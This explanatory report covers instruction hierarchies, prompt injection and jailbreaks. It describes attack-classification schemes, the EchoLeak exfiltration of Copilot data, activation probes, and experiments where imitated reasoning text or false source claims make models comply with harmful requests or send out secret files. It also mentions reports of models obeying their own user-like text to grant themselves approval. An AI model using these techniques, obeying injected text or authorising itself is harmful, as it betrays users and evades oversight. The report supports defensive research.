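# Instruction-hierarchy attacks on language models and their effect on internal harm signals

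## What an instruction hierarchy is and how internal signals are read

An instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by source to determine which one a language model should follow when two conflict. A language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next fragment. Chatbots, coding agents and email assistants run on such models and give them text from several parties at once. The company that built the model has its own rules. The business that deploys it adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that users usually don't see. The user types requests, and the software may fetch web pages or emails written by strangers.

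Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking instructions by their source in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They argued that many known attacks worked because models often gave system prompts the same priority as text from untrusted users and third parties. Developers now train models to follow such a ranking. An instruction-hierarchy attack is text that an attacker constructs to make a model disregard an instruction or trained rule that outranks the text's true source.

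When an attack of this kind succeeds, the model gives an answer it should have withheld. The model may have internally marked the request as harmful and answered anyway, or the attack may have weakened that internal mark. These failures call for different defences, but the answer alone doesn't show which one occurred. To tell them apart, researchers read the numbers that the model computes while producing its answer.

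### From a conversation to one stream of tokens

An application stores a conversation as a list of messages. OpenAI (2025) describes the format in its Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. Each message has content and a role, which names its source: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool. The application, not the model, sets the role.

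A chat template, which is a fixed formatting rule, then joins the messages in the list into a single sequence, with special markers to show where each message begins and which role it has. The software splits this sequence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them all to the model.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant when a parcel will arrive. The model first receives the system prompt and the question, and generates a request to a tracking tool. The software runs the tool, appends its output as a new message with the tool role, and sends the whole sequence through the model again. That single sequence now contains the shop's instructions, the customer's question, the model's tool request and the courier's data. Models that reason before answering also add their chain of thought, with its own label.

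A role label records where the application put a piece of text, not necessarily who wrote it. Developers using OpenAI's API can send "assistant" messages that no model generated. A user can paste in an article without noticing that it contains someone else's instructions, and the text will still be labeled "user".

Nothing in the stream forces the model to respect the labels. The markers are tokens too, and they enter the same computation as everything else. In *SoK*, a survey of how attackers build prompt injections, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) trace the vulnerability to this design, in which any token sequence in the input can in principle influence what the model does next. Wallace and colleagues compared language models with operating systems. A processor blocks ordinary programs from running privileged operations, whereas the language models of 2024 treated every instruction as if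 it ran in kernel mode, the state in which code has full access to the machine. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command, and engineers fixed it by no longer treating user input as privileged instructions. A chat template marks the boundary between command and data but doesn't enforce it. Training makes the model tend to respect that boundary but doesn't guarantee that it will. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that although the provider controls the markers, an attacker controls the style of the text between them.

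### The order of authority

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 sets out the order in most detail.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What overrides them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | No message of any kind |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Root |
| Developer | The application's builder, plus some defaults in the Spec | Root and system |
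| User | The end user, plus some defaults in the Spec | Any level above |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec, for instance on style | Any level above, even by implication |
| No authority | Assistant messages, tool output, quoted or untrusted text, images | Models should ignore instructions here unless a higher level delegates authority |

In this scheme, only OpenAI writes system messages, and application builders write developer messages. But Wallace and colleagues, like much of the research literature, use "system message" for the builder's instructions.

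To apply the order, a model should first collect every instruction that might apply to the request. It should then drop any that conflicts with the wording or evident intent of a higher one, and any that a later message at the same level has replaced. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer allows a mathematics tutor to give hints but not full solutions. If the student demands the full solution, the model should give another hint. In a second example, a system message declares a testing mode in which all safety policies are off. The model should still refuse a prohibited request, because the root rules rank higher than the system message. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing by default.

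Tool output has no authority of its own, but a user can give it some, for instance by asking an agent to follow the steps on a company wiki. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for October 2025 add that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool output as carrying implicit authority, if doing so fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. This exception makes the lowest level of the hierarchy harder to apply than it appears in the table. If an intruder has added a step to the wiki page that disables two-factor authentication, the model has to notice that the user didn't mean to delegate that step, and ask the user about it.

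The order of authority has changed over time. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues ranked system messages first, followed by user messages, model outputs and tool outputs. OpenAI gave its fixed rules and its system messages equal authority until September 2025, when it moved the fixed rules to a separate, higher level. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists a further revision on October 29, 2026, which reorganises the guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent.

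Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies less on ranked rules. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) consists mostly of considerations for the model to weigh, together with some things Claude should never do. Anthropic names three "principals" whose interests Claude has to balance when it helps: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its interface, and end users. Damianakis and Psounis condensed documents from several vendors into one set of tiers. Trained safety rules come first, followed by the provider's system prompt, the developer's prompt and the user's message. Tool output, web pages, uploaded files, messages from other agents and text quoted inside a user's message come last and have no authority. They caution that this is a summary, not an industry standard. Vendors disagree, for example, about how much weight a model's own earlier answers should carry.

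All these documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Training can lag behind the text, and a model can give correct answers in training for reasons that fail in new situations.

### Prompt injection and jailbreak

Prompt injection is an attack in which text overrides the trusted instructions of an application or a user. A jailbreak is an attack on the model's safety training, meant to obtain content that the model would otherwise refuse to produce. One attack can be both, because the first term describes an attack's method and the second describes its goal.

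Damianakis and Psounis divide the model's input into a system prompt *s*, a user message *u* and a set of outside data *d*, such as web pages and tool output. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and places the hostile text in *u*. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides the hostile text in *d*, and the user may be the victim.

Three cases show where the categories separate and where they meet.

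A prompt injection can break an application's rule without producing dangerous content. For example, a shop tells its support assistant to discuss only the shop's own products, and a user tricks it into recommending a competitor. A model without the shop's instructions could properly have made the same recommendation.

A jailbreak can target safety training alone. For example, a user might wrap a harmful request in a sentimental story about a relative and send it to a model that has no system prompt. The user is then trying to override only the rules the model learned in training.

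An attacker can falsely claim higher authority to obtain harmful content. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, the system message tells a chatbot to be helpful and harmless. The user then writes that the safety restrictions are off, as if someone entitled to lift them had done so, and asks for help with a phishing email. By the definitions above, this attack is both a prompt injection and a jailbreak.

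In the third case, the model has two separate reasons to refuse. The user has no authority under the instruction hierarchy to lift the restrictions, and the request is harmful whoever makes it. An attack might defeat either reason or both.

Researchers differ on whether the same false announcement counts as prompt injection when the model has no system prompt. Under Damianakis and Psounis's definition it does not, however official it sounds, because there is no application or user instruction to override. Ye and colleagues do count a jailbreak as prompt injection if it impersonates a more privileged role. This matters when comparing results, since two papers on "prompt injection" may have tested attacks with quite different targets. The distinction matters somewhat less under OpenAI's order, which places trained rules at the top of the hierarchy, because a jailbreak then violates the hierarchy's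 highest level.

The usual measure for all of these is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. In one experiment by Ye and colleagues, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to steal a file of secrets, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. Success is harder to judge when the goal is harmful text, because a grader must decide whether the answer really helps.

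The rate also depends on which attacks it includes. Damianakis and Psounis define the attacker's aim as the highest success probability that any text can reach. A benchmark measures the average over a fixed list of texts, which can be low even when the maximum is high. In two public competitions they examined, about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their objective. If an attacker could make 100 independent attempts at 2% each, the chance of at least one success would be about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, and people learn from their failures. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, approached 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

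### Activations and probes

Researchers cannot tell from an attack's success rate why it worked. As Ye and colleagues observe, a model that obeys the wrong text may have misidentified the text's source, or may have represented the source correctly and ignored the hierarchy. Similarly, a model that complies with a harmful request may have failed to represent the harm, or may have represented it and complied anyway. Researchers examine the model's activations to distinguish these cases.

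A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model updates the vector at every position, drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. A model with 40 layers that reads 500 tokens produces 20,000 activations, so researchers have to choose which to study.

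In a typical chat model, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last prompt token is the first whose activation can reflect the entire prompt. Prompt-side measurements use activations recorded while the model processes the prompt, and response-side measurements use those recorded while it generates the answer. The two can differ because each new answer token becomes part of the input for the next.

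A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. A researcher collects activations from labeled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits a formula that predicts the label. The common linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The researcher then tests the probe on examples not used in training.

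A probe can be accurate without detecting the property it is meant to detect. For example, if all the harmful examples are short and all the harmless ones long, it can score perfectly by measuring length. Ye and colleagues faced a similar problem when they built probes for roles. In ordinary conversations, text with a user label also reads like a user's text, so a probe could succeed by picking up style alone. They therefore took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five different role labels (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). Because the content was identical across the five versions, the probe could learn to distinguish them only by the label. They trained one such probe at each layer.

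The researchers tested the probes on a correctly labelled conversation about gardening, though the training text had contained no conversations. On average, the probes gave the reasoning role a probability of 85% for tokens from the model's reasoning, 3% for user tokens and 5% for tokens from the assistant's answers. The probes evidently generalize to real dialogue.

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a simple formula can extract information about a property from the model's activations. The model may not use that information. For example, a probe could detect harmfulness perfectly in a model that answers every harmful request.

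### Directions, steering and ablation

Activations are points in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector, and many properties seem to correspond to a direction in that space, so that moving along it means more of the property. The simplest way to find one is the difference of means. A researcher runs two contrasting sets of prompts through the model, records the activation at the same layer and token position for each prompt, averages within each set, and subtracts:

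*direction = mean activation on set A − mean activation on set B*

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If harmful prompts average (5, 2) and harmless prompts average (1, 2), the difference is (4, 0), so the direction uses only the first number. A new prompt with activation (4, 3) then scores 4, close to the harmful average of 5. Such a score, or the output of a probe, can serve as a harm signal, which measures how strongly the activations represent content as harmful.

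Subtracting the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful prompts gives a direction that captures every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones, so the direction can mix harmfulness with the model's upcoming refusal. Separating the two requires prompts where only one is present, such as harmless requests that the model refuses.

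To find out whether a direction has any effect on behaviour, researchers intervene while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

*new activation = old activation + strength × direction*

The direction in the example, scaled to length 1, is (1, 0). Steering a harmless prompt at (1, 2) along it with strength 3 moves the prompt to (4, 2), close to the harmful average. If the model now refuses a request that it would otherwise have answered, the change along that direction caused the refusal. Ablation instead removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction, turning (4, 3) into (0, 3), and the researcher checks whether the behaviour disappears. Researchers also use "ablation" more loosely for experiments that remove a feature from the text of an attack and don't alter the activations directly.

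Interventions give stronger evidence than probes, but they can also mislead. A large enough change to the activations in almost any direction disrupts a model's output, so careful researchers compare the result with the effect of an equally large change in a random direction. Steering can also produce activations that no ordinary prompt would, and the effect may then be weak evidence of how the model normally works. When an ablation changes nothing, the model may hold the same information along another direction or at a layer the researcher did not ablate.

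All of these methods require access to a model's internal computation. Outside researchers can therefore apply them to models with public weights, but they can usually measure only the text that a closed commercial model writes.

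## The kinds of attack and how they are classified

Prompt injections differ in their wording, their route to the model and the attacker's goal. More than twenty public datasets collect them, but the datasets have no shared set of categories. Some sort attacks by route, some by goal, and others by the method that generated the text. Two defences with the same score on different datasets may therefore have been tested against quite different attacks.

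Damianakis and Psounis built a taxonomy called PIAtlas that classifies attacks only by how the injected text is constructed. They hold the attacker's request fixed and ask what else in the text can change. In their running example, the attacker wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. The attacker could write the request as a bare order, present it as a system notice, put it in code or add a reason for obeying. The class does not depend on the attacker's goal, how the text was generated or how it reaches the model, so the same text has the same class whether a user types it or a web page contains it.

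The classes come from a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction in its input. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, recognises an instruction and ranks it against the others, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within a situation, and chooses the form of its reply. Each of these six decisions depends on a different part of the text, which the attacker can alter separately. Damianakis and Psounis offer this account as a description of behaviour and do not claim that models contain six matching components.

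### The six classes of PIAtlas

The simplest class of attack is instruction manipulation. The attacker's text may cancel earlier instructions, add a step to the user's task or mark a command as important. Models are vulnerable because developers train them to follow instructions, and because models only weakly distinguish instructions from other text. Developers counter these attacks with hierarchy training and with detectors that check whether a model is departing from the user's task.

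In structural spoofing, the attacker makes injected text appear to come from a trusted source by copying the format of a trusted message, for instance with a false role label, an invented earlier exchange or a fake tool result. Training on conversations makes a model rely on their format, so it can treat an imitation as having the same authority as a real message. The matching defence is structural separation, in which the application clearly marks untrusted text or keeps it apart from the instructions.

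Obfuscation makes an attacker's command harder to inspect while keeping its meaning. The attacker encodes the command, translates it, rewords it or splits it into pieces. This can work because filters and safety training deal mostly with plain, familiar text, while a capable model can still read the disguised version. A defender can decode and normalise text before checking it, or flag statistically improbable text.

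An attacker can also leave the command readable and supply a reason to obey it, which PIAtlas calls social engineering. The attacker might pose as the reader's boss, claim there is an emergency or cite a respectable purpose. Models learn from human writing, in which people often give in to such pressure, and developers then train them to be helpful. Defenders can train models to resist persuasion and can check claims of authority outside the prompt, where the attacker's text has no influence.

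Scenario framing replaces the situation in which the model judges a request by giving the model another identity, placing it in a story or game, or declaring a special operating mode. These attacks can work because safety behaviour depends partly on the assistant setting in which the model learned it, and because models are good at playing roles. The defences are to train the model to behave the same way in every setting and to limit the personas it may adopt.

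In output coercion, the attacker controls the form of the reply by demanding a particular opening, forbidding refusal or prescribing a format that leaves no room for an objection. A model writes one token at a time and tends to continue as it began, so a reply that begins without a refusal often goes on to complete the task. Developers can run a classifier over the output, restrict users' ability to write the start of the model's answer, and check that the reply has the format the application expects.

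Some attacks look alike and are classified by the part of the text that makes them work. A claim of authority in ordinary prose is social engineering, but the same claim made through a false system label is structural spoofing. A real-world research purpose gives the model a reason to comply, whereas a fictional laboratory changes the situation presented to it. Arguing that the model has no need to refuse is social engineering, while forbidding it to refuse is output coercion. Hiding text from human readers through page formatting belongs to no class, because the model still receives the same text, and Damianakis and Psounis count it as delivery.

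### How well the scheme holds up

To test PIAtlas on real attacks, Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets containing 868,374 records and removed exact duplicates, which left 444,498 distinct instructions. They labelled 8,663 of these as templates, meaning reusable attack wordings with the specific request taken out. Thirteen benchmarks supplied 4,663 of the templates. The other 4,000 are a random sample from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and adapted their attempts to its defences.

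A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned the labels and had to quote the words that justified each one. The paper's first author labelled 300 records without seeing the model's labels or the source datasets. The two sets of class labels agreed with an F1 score of 0.97. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found, and a perfect score is 1. The score was 0.92 for the 34 finer techniques below PIAtlas's six classes. The model and the author agreed less often on a record's complete set of labels, choosing exactly the same classes for 87.3% of the records and exactly the same techniques for 56%.

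The only human labeller in this check also designed the scheme. The check is therefore good evidence that the model applies the categories as their designer does, but it is unknown whether independent readers would apply them the same way.

Damianakis and Psounis also compared PIAtlas with 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes, containing 1,488 categories in total. They placed 779 of these in at least one class. The remaining 709 describe something other than how an attack is constructed, such as the attacker's goal, and none required a seventh class. Damianakis and Psounis still call six a heuristic number of classes. For example, social engineering and scenario framing could merge if models handle reasons and situations in a single decision. Labelling attack texts cannot determine whether models do this, because it depends on what happens inside the model.

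A further test grouped the benchmark templates without using labels. The researchers converted the templates into vectors with a sentence encoder, a separate model that places similar texts close together, and instructed it to represent rhetorical strategy and ignore topic. Automatic clusters of these vectors agreed with the PIAtlas labels at 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grouping the templates by benchmark gave 0.40. So the encoder captured some of the templates' construction, but the vectors still strongly reflected each benchmark's house style. Pairs of templates that used identical techniques but came from different benchmarks shared a cluster in only 0.2% of cases, against 4.8% for random pairs.

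### Attacks combine classes

Attacks tend to combine a few elements. The median benchmark template contains two classes and three techniques. About 38% of templates contain one class, 77% contain one or two, and none contains more than five.

Instruction manipulation appears in 99% of the templates, partly because every injection gives an instruction and a command with no other feature goes into this class by default. A typical two-class attack is therefore a command plus one other technique. The most common other class is structural spoofing, in 1,633 templates, followed by social engineering, in 1,360.

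The competition attacks have a different mix.

| Class | Share of benchmark templates | Share of competition templates |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Structural spoofing | 35.3% | 75.6% |
| Obfuscation | 5.4% | 68.7% |
| Social engineering | 29.5% | 66.6% |
| Scenario framing | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| Output coercion | 8.4% | 11.8% |

Correcting for disagreements with the human labels lowers the competition figures for obfuscation and social engineering to about 63% and 59%. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that when people can observe a defence, they turn to methods that benchmarks rarely include, especially disguising the command and forging its source.

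The gap between the benchmarks and the competition is better supported for obfuscation and structural spoofing than for social engineering. Agent Security Bench supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark templates. It combines five wordings with 400 tool names and contains almost no obfuscation or social engineering. If it is excluded, the published figures imply that about 9% of the remaining templates use obfuscation and about 32% use structural spoofing, both still far below the competition. The share using social engineering rises to about 52%, which removes most of the gap for that method.

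All the competition data also come from one contest about one email assistant, and the sample over-represents submissions that got the assistant to use its email tool. Most submissions to the contest failed. The table records what attackers tried but gives no success rate for any class.

The classification shows a weakness in common tests of defences, which cover only some of the six classes of attack. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, covers four, while InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench cover two each. None of the three includes scenario framing. A low attack success rate on one of these benchmarks is therefore evidence only about the classes it covers.

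*AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) reports success rates for ten categories of attack, but these rates cannot be used to compare how well the categories work on real models. Wang wrote 25 prompts for each category and ran them against filters in a rule-based simulation. An attack succeeded if it passed the filter, whether or not a model would then have obeyed it, so every category scored 100% when there was no filter. Wang calculated the rates for combined attacks from a formula that includes an assumed bonus for each pair, without testing the combinations.

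### Nine dimensions that include the user and the system

PIAtlas classifies a text without reference to the task or the software around it. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) argue that this context is essential, because the same sentence can be an attack in one setting and a legitimate instruction in another. Suppose a document contains an instruction to send the finished report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has fallen for an injection if the user wanted a summary of the document, but it has acted correctly if the user told it to carry out the document's instructions.

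They therefore classify the injected instruction together with the user's task and the system that processes it. Their scheme covers only indirect injection, whereas PIAtlas also covers direct injection by the user. Their scheme has nine dimensions with two values each, which gives 512 possible profiles. They included a dimension only if changing its value would change what a defence has to observe, where it has to intervene or what it has to assume.

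| Dimension | The two values | What it means for a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | The system treats the source as untrusted, or as trusted | Restrictions on untrusted sources miss an attack from a trusted one |
| Fragmentation | One text, or several that work together | A filter that checks each input separately can miss the combination |
| Visibility | The user's normal view shows the text, or hides it | Human review fails if the agent receives text the reviewer cannot see |
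| Interpretability | A reviewer can read it directly, or has to decode or translate it | The model may understand text that a reviewer or detector does not |
| Conditionality | No trigger, or a stated condition | A test run that never meets the condition finds nothing |
| Agent state | No lasting change, or a change to memory or settings | Deleting the original text leaves a stored rule in place |
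| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task, or related | Related instructions are harder to tell from legitimate task content |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content | A check on the list of actions misses a false amount or a wrong recipient |
| Original task | The attacker disrupts it, or lets it finish | A correct answer does not rule out a harmful side effect |

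Three of these dimensions depend on the attack text, three on the system, and three on how the attack relates to the user's task. The same attack text can therefore have a different profile when the user asks for something else.

Some labels also depend on how broadly the annotator defines the task. For example, Chang and colleagues treated booking a hotel and booking a flight as separate topics, though a travel company might see them as one. When they had language models assign the labels, the results differed from the human labels mainly in such cases.

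### What nine benchmarks leave untested

Chang and colleagues applied the scheme to nine benchmarks. Most of the attacks were visible, readable and unconditional, were not split into parts, and made no lasting change to the agent. The other values appeared mainly in benchmarks built to study them.

They then checked which values occur together. The nine dimensions form 36 pairs, each with four combinations of values, for a total of 144. Nineteen of these combinations, or 13.2%, appeared in none of the nine benchmarks. The gaps were concentrated among values describing attacks that need extra construction or extra system features, such as memory. Of the 36 combinations made up entirely of those values, 15 were missing.

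Even this count is based on a lenient standard. The researchers counted a combination as covered if any one benchmark contained it, however few the examples, and they made an allowance for encoded attacks because anyone can encode an existing attack. Coverage of pairs is also weak evidence that the benchmarks cover profiles with three or more unusual properties.

How varied LLMail-Inject looks depends on the classification scheme. Under PIAtlas, its templates look varied, with five of the six classes each appearing in at least 5% of them. The dataset contains over 200,000 distinct attack texts, but the organisers fixed the attacker's goal and intended effect in just four scenarios, so Chang and colleagues recorded only four main configurations. A defence could withstand every text in the dataset without being tested against an attack that stores a rule in an agent's memory.

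A small experiment tested whether such gaps matter. The researchers took 40 attack cases from AgentDojo's office tasks and used a language model to rewrite each one so that it was conditional, related to the user's task and aimed only at the content of the agent's actions. None of the original attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, but seven of the rewritten ones did. When the researchers added four different defences in turn, the number of successes ranged from one to eight.

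The comparison between original and rewritten cases is fair in one respect, since each pair started from the same material. But the researchers chose a model that already resisted every original, so the success rate could only go up. They also changed three properties at once, so it is impossible to tell which one mattered. With 40 cases, the difference between seven and eight successes is too small to draw any conclusion about the defences.

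### EchoLeak under both schemes

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security demonstrated it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May 2025 and that public disclosure followed in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the vulnerability against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

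The attacker only had to email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, the retrieval system could place that email in the model's input alongside internal documents. Instructions in the email led Copilot to put confidential data in a web address in its reply. The program that displayed the reply loaded the address automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Three safeguards failed: a classifier meant to detect injected instructions, a filter meant to remove outside links from replies, and a browser rule limiting which sites the page could load content from.

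Damianakis and Psounis put the email in two PIAtlas classes, instruction manipulation and social engineering. The first applies because the email's author presented the commands as routine steps for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, which helped the commands get past the classifier. The second applies because the author used compliance as a pretext for keeping the email out of the answer. The automatic retrieval, the web address and the browser's behaviour are part of the attack's delivery, which PIAtlas doesn't classify.

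Chang and colleagues did not label EchoLeak, but most of the nine values follow from the published accounts. The source was an outside email, which a system would ordinarily treat as untrusted. The whole attack was in one message, whose text was readable and visible to anyone who opened it. Reddy and Gujral call the instructions hidden, meaning that they were disguised as normal business content. The accounts don't mention a trigger condition or any change to Copilot's memory. The attack also let the user's task finish, since a visible failure might have revealed the attack.

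The labels for topic and intended effect are less certain. The topic depends on the employee's question, which the attacker did not control. The intended effect depends on how the confidential data reached the model. If the employee's question had already brought the data in, the email changed only the content of the reply. If the email caused Copilot to fetch more documents, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* suggests, it also changed Copilot's actions.

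If EchoLeak is read as a content-only attack, it was hard to catch because an attack that alters only content and lets the task finish passes both a check for unexpected actions and a check that the user received a proper answer. The defender would have to control what information can leave in a reply, or limit how an outside email can influence a reply that draws on internal files.

A developer who wants to improve a classifier's training examples would learn more from PIAtlas. Its two labels point to commands addressed to people and to bureaucratic pretexts, and the developer could collect or generate more of both. But the labels don't show that the link filter and the browser rule needed attention. This is a common limitation. Damianakis and Psounis examined thirteen disclosed incidents and found at most three classes in each, and much of the ingenuity was in how the text arrived or how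 the data left.

The nine dimensions help a system's operator decide which controls a product needs and which attacks it can rule out. For example, an assistant without memory has no stored rules to protect. The dimensions are less useful for predicting how an attack will be worded. A polite request with a false excuse and a forged system notice can have the same value on all nine dimensions, although a model may respond to them differently. Neither scheme records whether a persona or an encoding weakens the model's harm signal.

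### When the software raises the rank of the text

In structural spoofing, the injected text keeps its true, low-ranking label, and the attacker tries to mislead the model about its source. Sometimes the software around the model gives the text a higher-ranking label, so the attacker doesn't need to deceive the model. An agent program assembles a new input for each call to the model, and may copy in passages from earlier work, from storage or from another agent. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, showed that coding-agent programs can lose track of a passage's origin at this stage and present text from a tool as a user or system message.

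In this case, the model correctly applies the hierarchy by treating text with a user label as a user's instruction. The software mislabelled the text before the model received it. Training the model to respect the hierarchy more strictly would not help, and might make it follow the mislabelled text more reliably. A probe for roles would not reveal the error either, because the role it detected would match the label. To prevent the error, the software has to record where each passage came from and preserve that record whenever it builds a new input.

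PIAtlas has no class for this kind of relabelling, since the wording need not change. It would class a plain command only as instruction manipulation, and the relabelling as delivery. The nine-dimension scheme comes closer because its source label records the trust the system assigns, correctly or not.

Chang and colleagues describe a similar problem with memory. In one disclosed attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a document caused the assistant to store an instruction that influenced its answers in later conversations. Once an assistant has saved an instruction from an untrusted document, it may read it back as trusted guidance. Restrictions that apply only to untrusted sources would then no longer cover the instruction, even if the user had deleted the document.

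## How a model judges who is speaking

Even when the software labels every passage correctly, a model can internally represent text as having the role it sounds like rather than the role on its label. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. For example, a command on a web page has a tool label and so has no authority, but the model may obey the command as it would obey the user if it represents the text as the user's words.

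### How a role probe works

Ye and colleagues trained the role probes described earlier to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. For each model, they took 250 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and made a copy under each of the five labels, which gave about 1,250 sequences and 1.28 million tokens. Because the passages were the same under every label, a probe could not learn style instead of role. They ran the sequences through the model and recorded activations from the passage but not from the label's tokens, so the probe had to rely on the label's effect on the words that followed it.

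At each layer they fitted a multinomial logistic regression, which is a linear probe with more than two possible answers. It has a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* for every role. Given an activation *h*, it computes a score for each role and turns the scores into probabilities:

*P(role r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)*

The sum in the denominator runs over all the roles. Ye and colleagues call a token's probability for the user role its "Userness", for the tool role its "Toolness", and for the model's own reasoning its "CoTness", from "chain of thought".

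Even with identical passages, position could have revealed the role. Some chat templates place the final answer after a block of reasoning, so answer text would always come later in the sequence. To prevent this, the researchers put filler of random length in the reasoning block, added matching filler before the other roles' text, and excluded all the filler from training.

They accepted a probe only if it was accurate on new neutral passages and identified roles in real, correctly labelled conversations. The probe's role probabilities always add up to one, so it cannot indicate that a token has no role.

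### One conversation under three labellings

The main demonstration used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weights reasoning model from OpenAI, and the short gardening conversation mentioned earlier. With correct labels, the model's reasoning in that conversation averaged 85% CoTness.

The researchers then deleted every label and ran the same words through the model again. The reasoning text still averaged 83% CoTness, and the user's questions averaged 75% Userness, so labels are not the only thing that can produce the signal.

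Finally, Ye and colleagues put the whole conversation inside a single user label, as happens when someone pastes imitated text into a chat message. The reasoning-style text averaged 85% CoTness and 2% Userness. They infer that the label and the style shift activations along the same direction, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

One conversation with one model is weak evidence, so the researchers repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations from public datasets. They kept the human-written messages and had each model generate its own replies, so that the assistant text was in that model's style. They then placed all the text under a tool label, as happens when an agent reads a web page containing a user-like command. The table gives the results for the user-style text.

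| Model | Userness, user label | Userness, tool label | Toolness, user label | Toolness, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 4.1% | 19.5% |

Changing the label to tool lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If the label decided the role, Userness would have dropped close to zero. Text in the assistant's style was at least as resistant to relabeling, with 85% to 98% of the probability still on the assistant role. The pattern held from the early layers onward.

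For system messages, position seems to matter more than style. In another test on gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues removed the labels from conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted the model's standard system prompt, correctly labelled, at token 100. The prompt scored about 5% on average for the system role, while unlabelled text at the start of the sequence scored close to 100%. This agrees with earlier evidence that models learn position as a shortcut during role training. Ye and colleagues did not test other models, and they note that system-prompt training differs considerably between models.

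### From misread roles to successful attacks

A model normally acts on the conclusions of its own reasoning without re-examining them, so it could trust text that it takes for its own reasoning more than any user message. Ye and colleagues tested this by adding text that imitates the model's reasoning to 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the requests without the added text, but the attack succeeded about 61% of the time on average with it. Absurd justifications in the imitated reasoning worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%).

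The researchers then tested whether the style of the text was responsible. They had another language model rewrite each imitation, keeping the argument but dropping the features typical of the target model's reasoning. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the original imitations had an average CoTness of 79%, higher than the 68% average for the model's real reasoning. After the rewrite, the imitations averaged 29%, and most of the probability moved to the user role. When the researchers removed only some of the stylistic features, CoTness and the success rate fell together by smaller amounts.

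They also pooled the original and rewritten versions, 626 attempts in all, and sorted them by CoTness. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest band to 90% in the highest. This trend is weaker support than it looks, because the rewritten texts have both low CoTness and low success rates, so the curve partly repeats the comparison between the two versions.

A separate experiment used ordinary prompt injection, without imitated reasoning. The researchers gave an agent running on gpt-oss-20b the task described earlier, which was to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to steal a file of secrets. They placed the same command in 212 different wrappers. Some labelled the text as coming from a user, some gave another source and some gave none. The researchers measured Userness only on the command, not the wrapper.

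Across 1,000 attempts, the agent tried to send the file 2% of the time in the lowest Userness band and 70% in the highest. Wrappers that named the user as the source made up 24% of the set and all of the top 5% by Userness. So a false statement in plain words about a command's source changed the command's Userness.

Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that included the role each wrapper claimed, to check whether Userness was merely higher in wrappers that were better attacks for other reasons. Userness still predicted success. They estimated that, among wrappers claiming the same role, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

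Role confusion can also arise without an attacker. In a June 2026 write-up of their work, Ye and colleagues cite reports of Claude models writing text that reads like a user's command, then treating it as a real instruction on a later turn. An agent that does this could give itself permission for an action that a person was meant to approve.

### Whether the boundary exists inside the model

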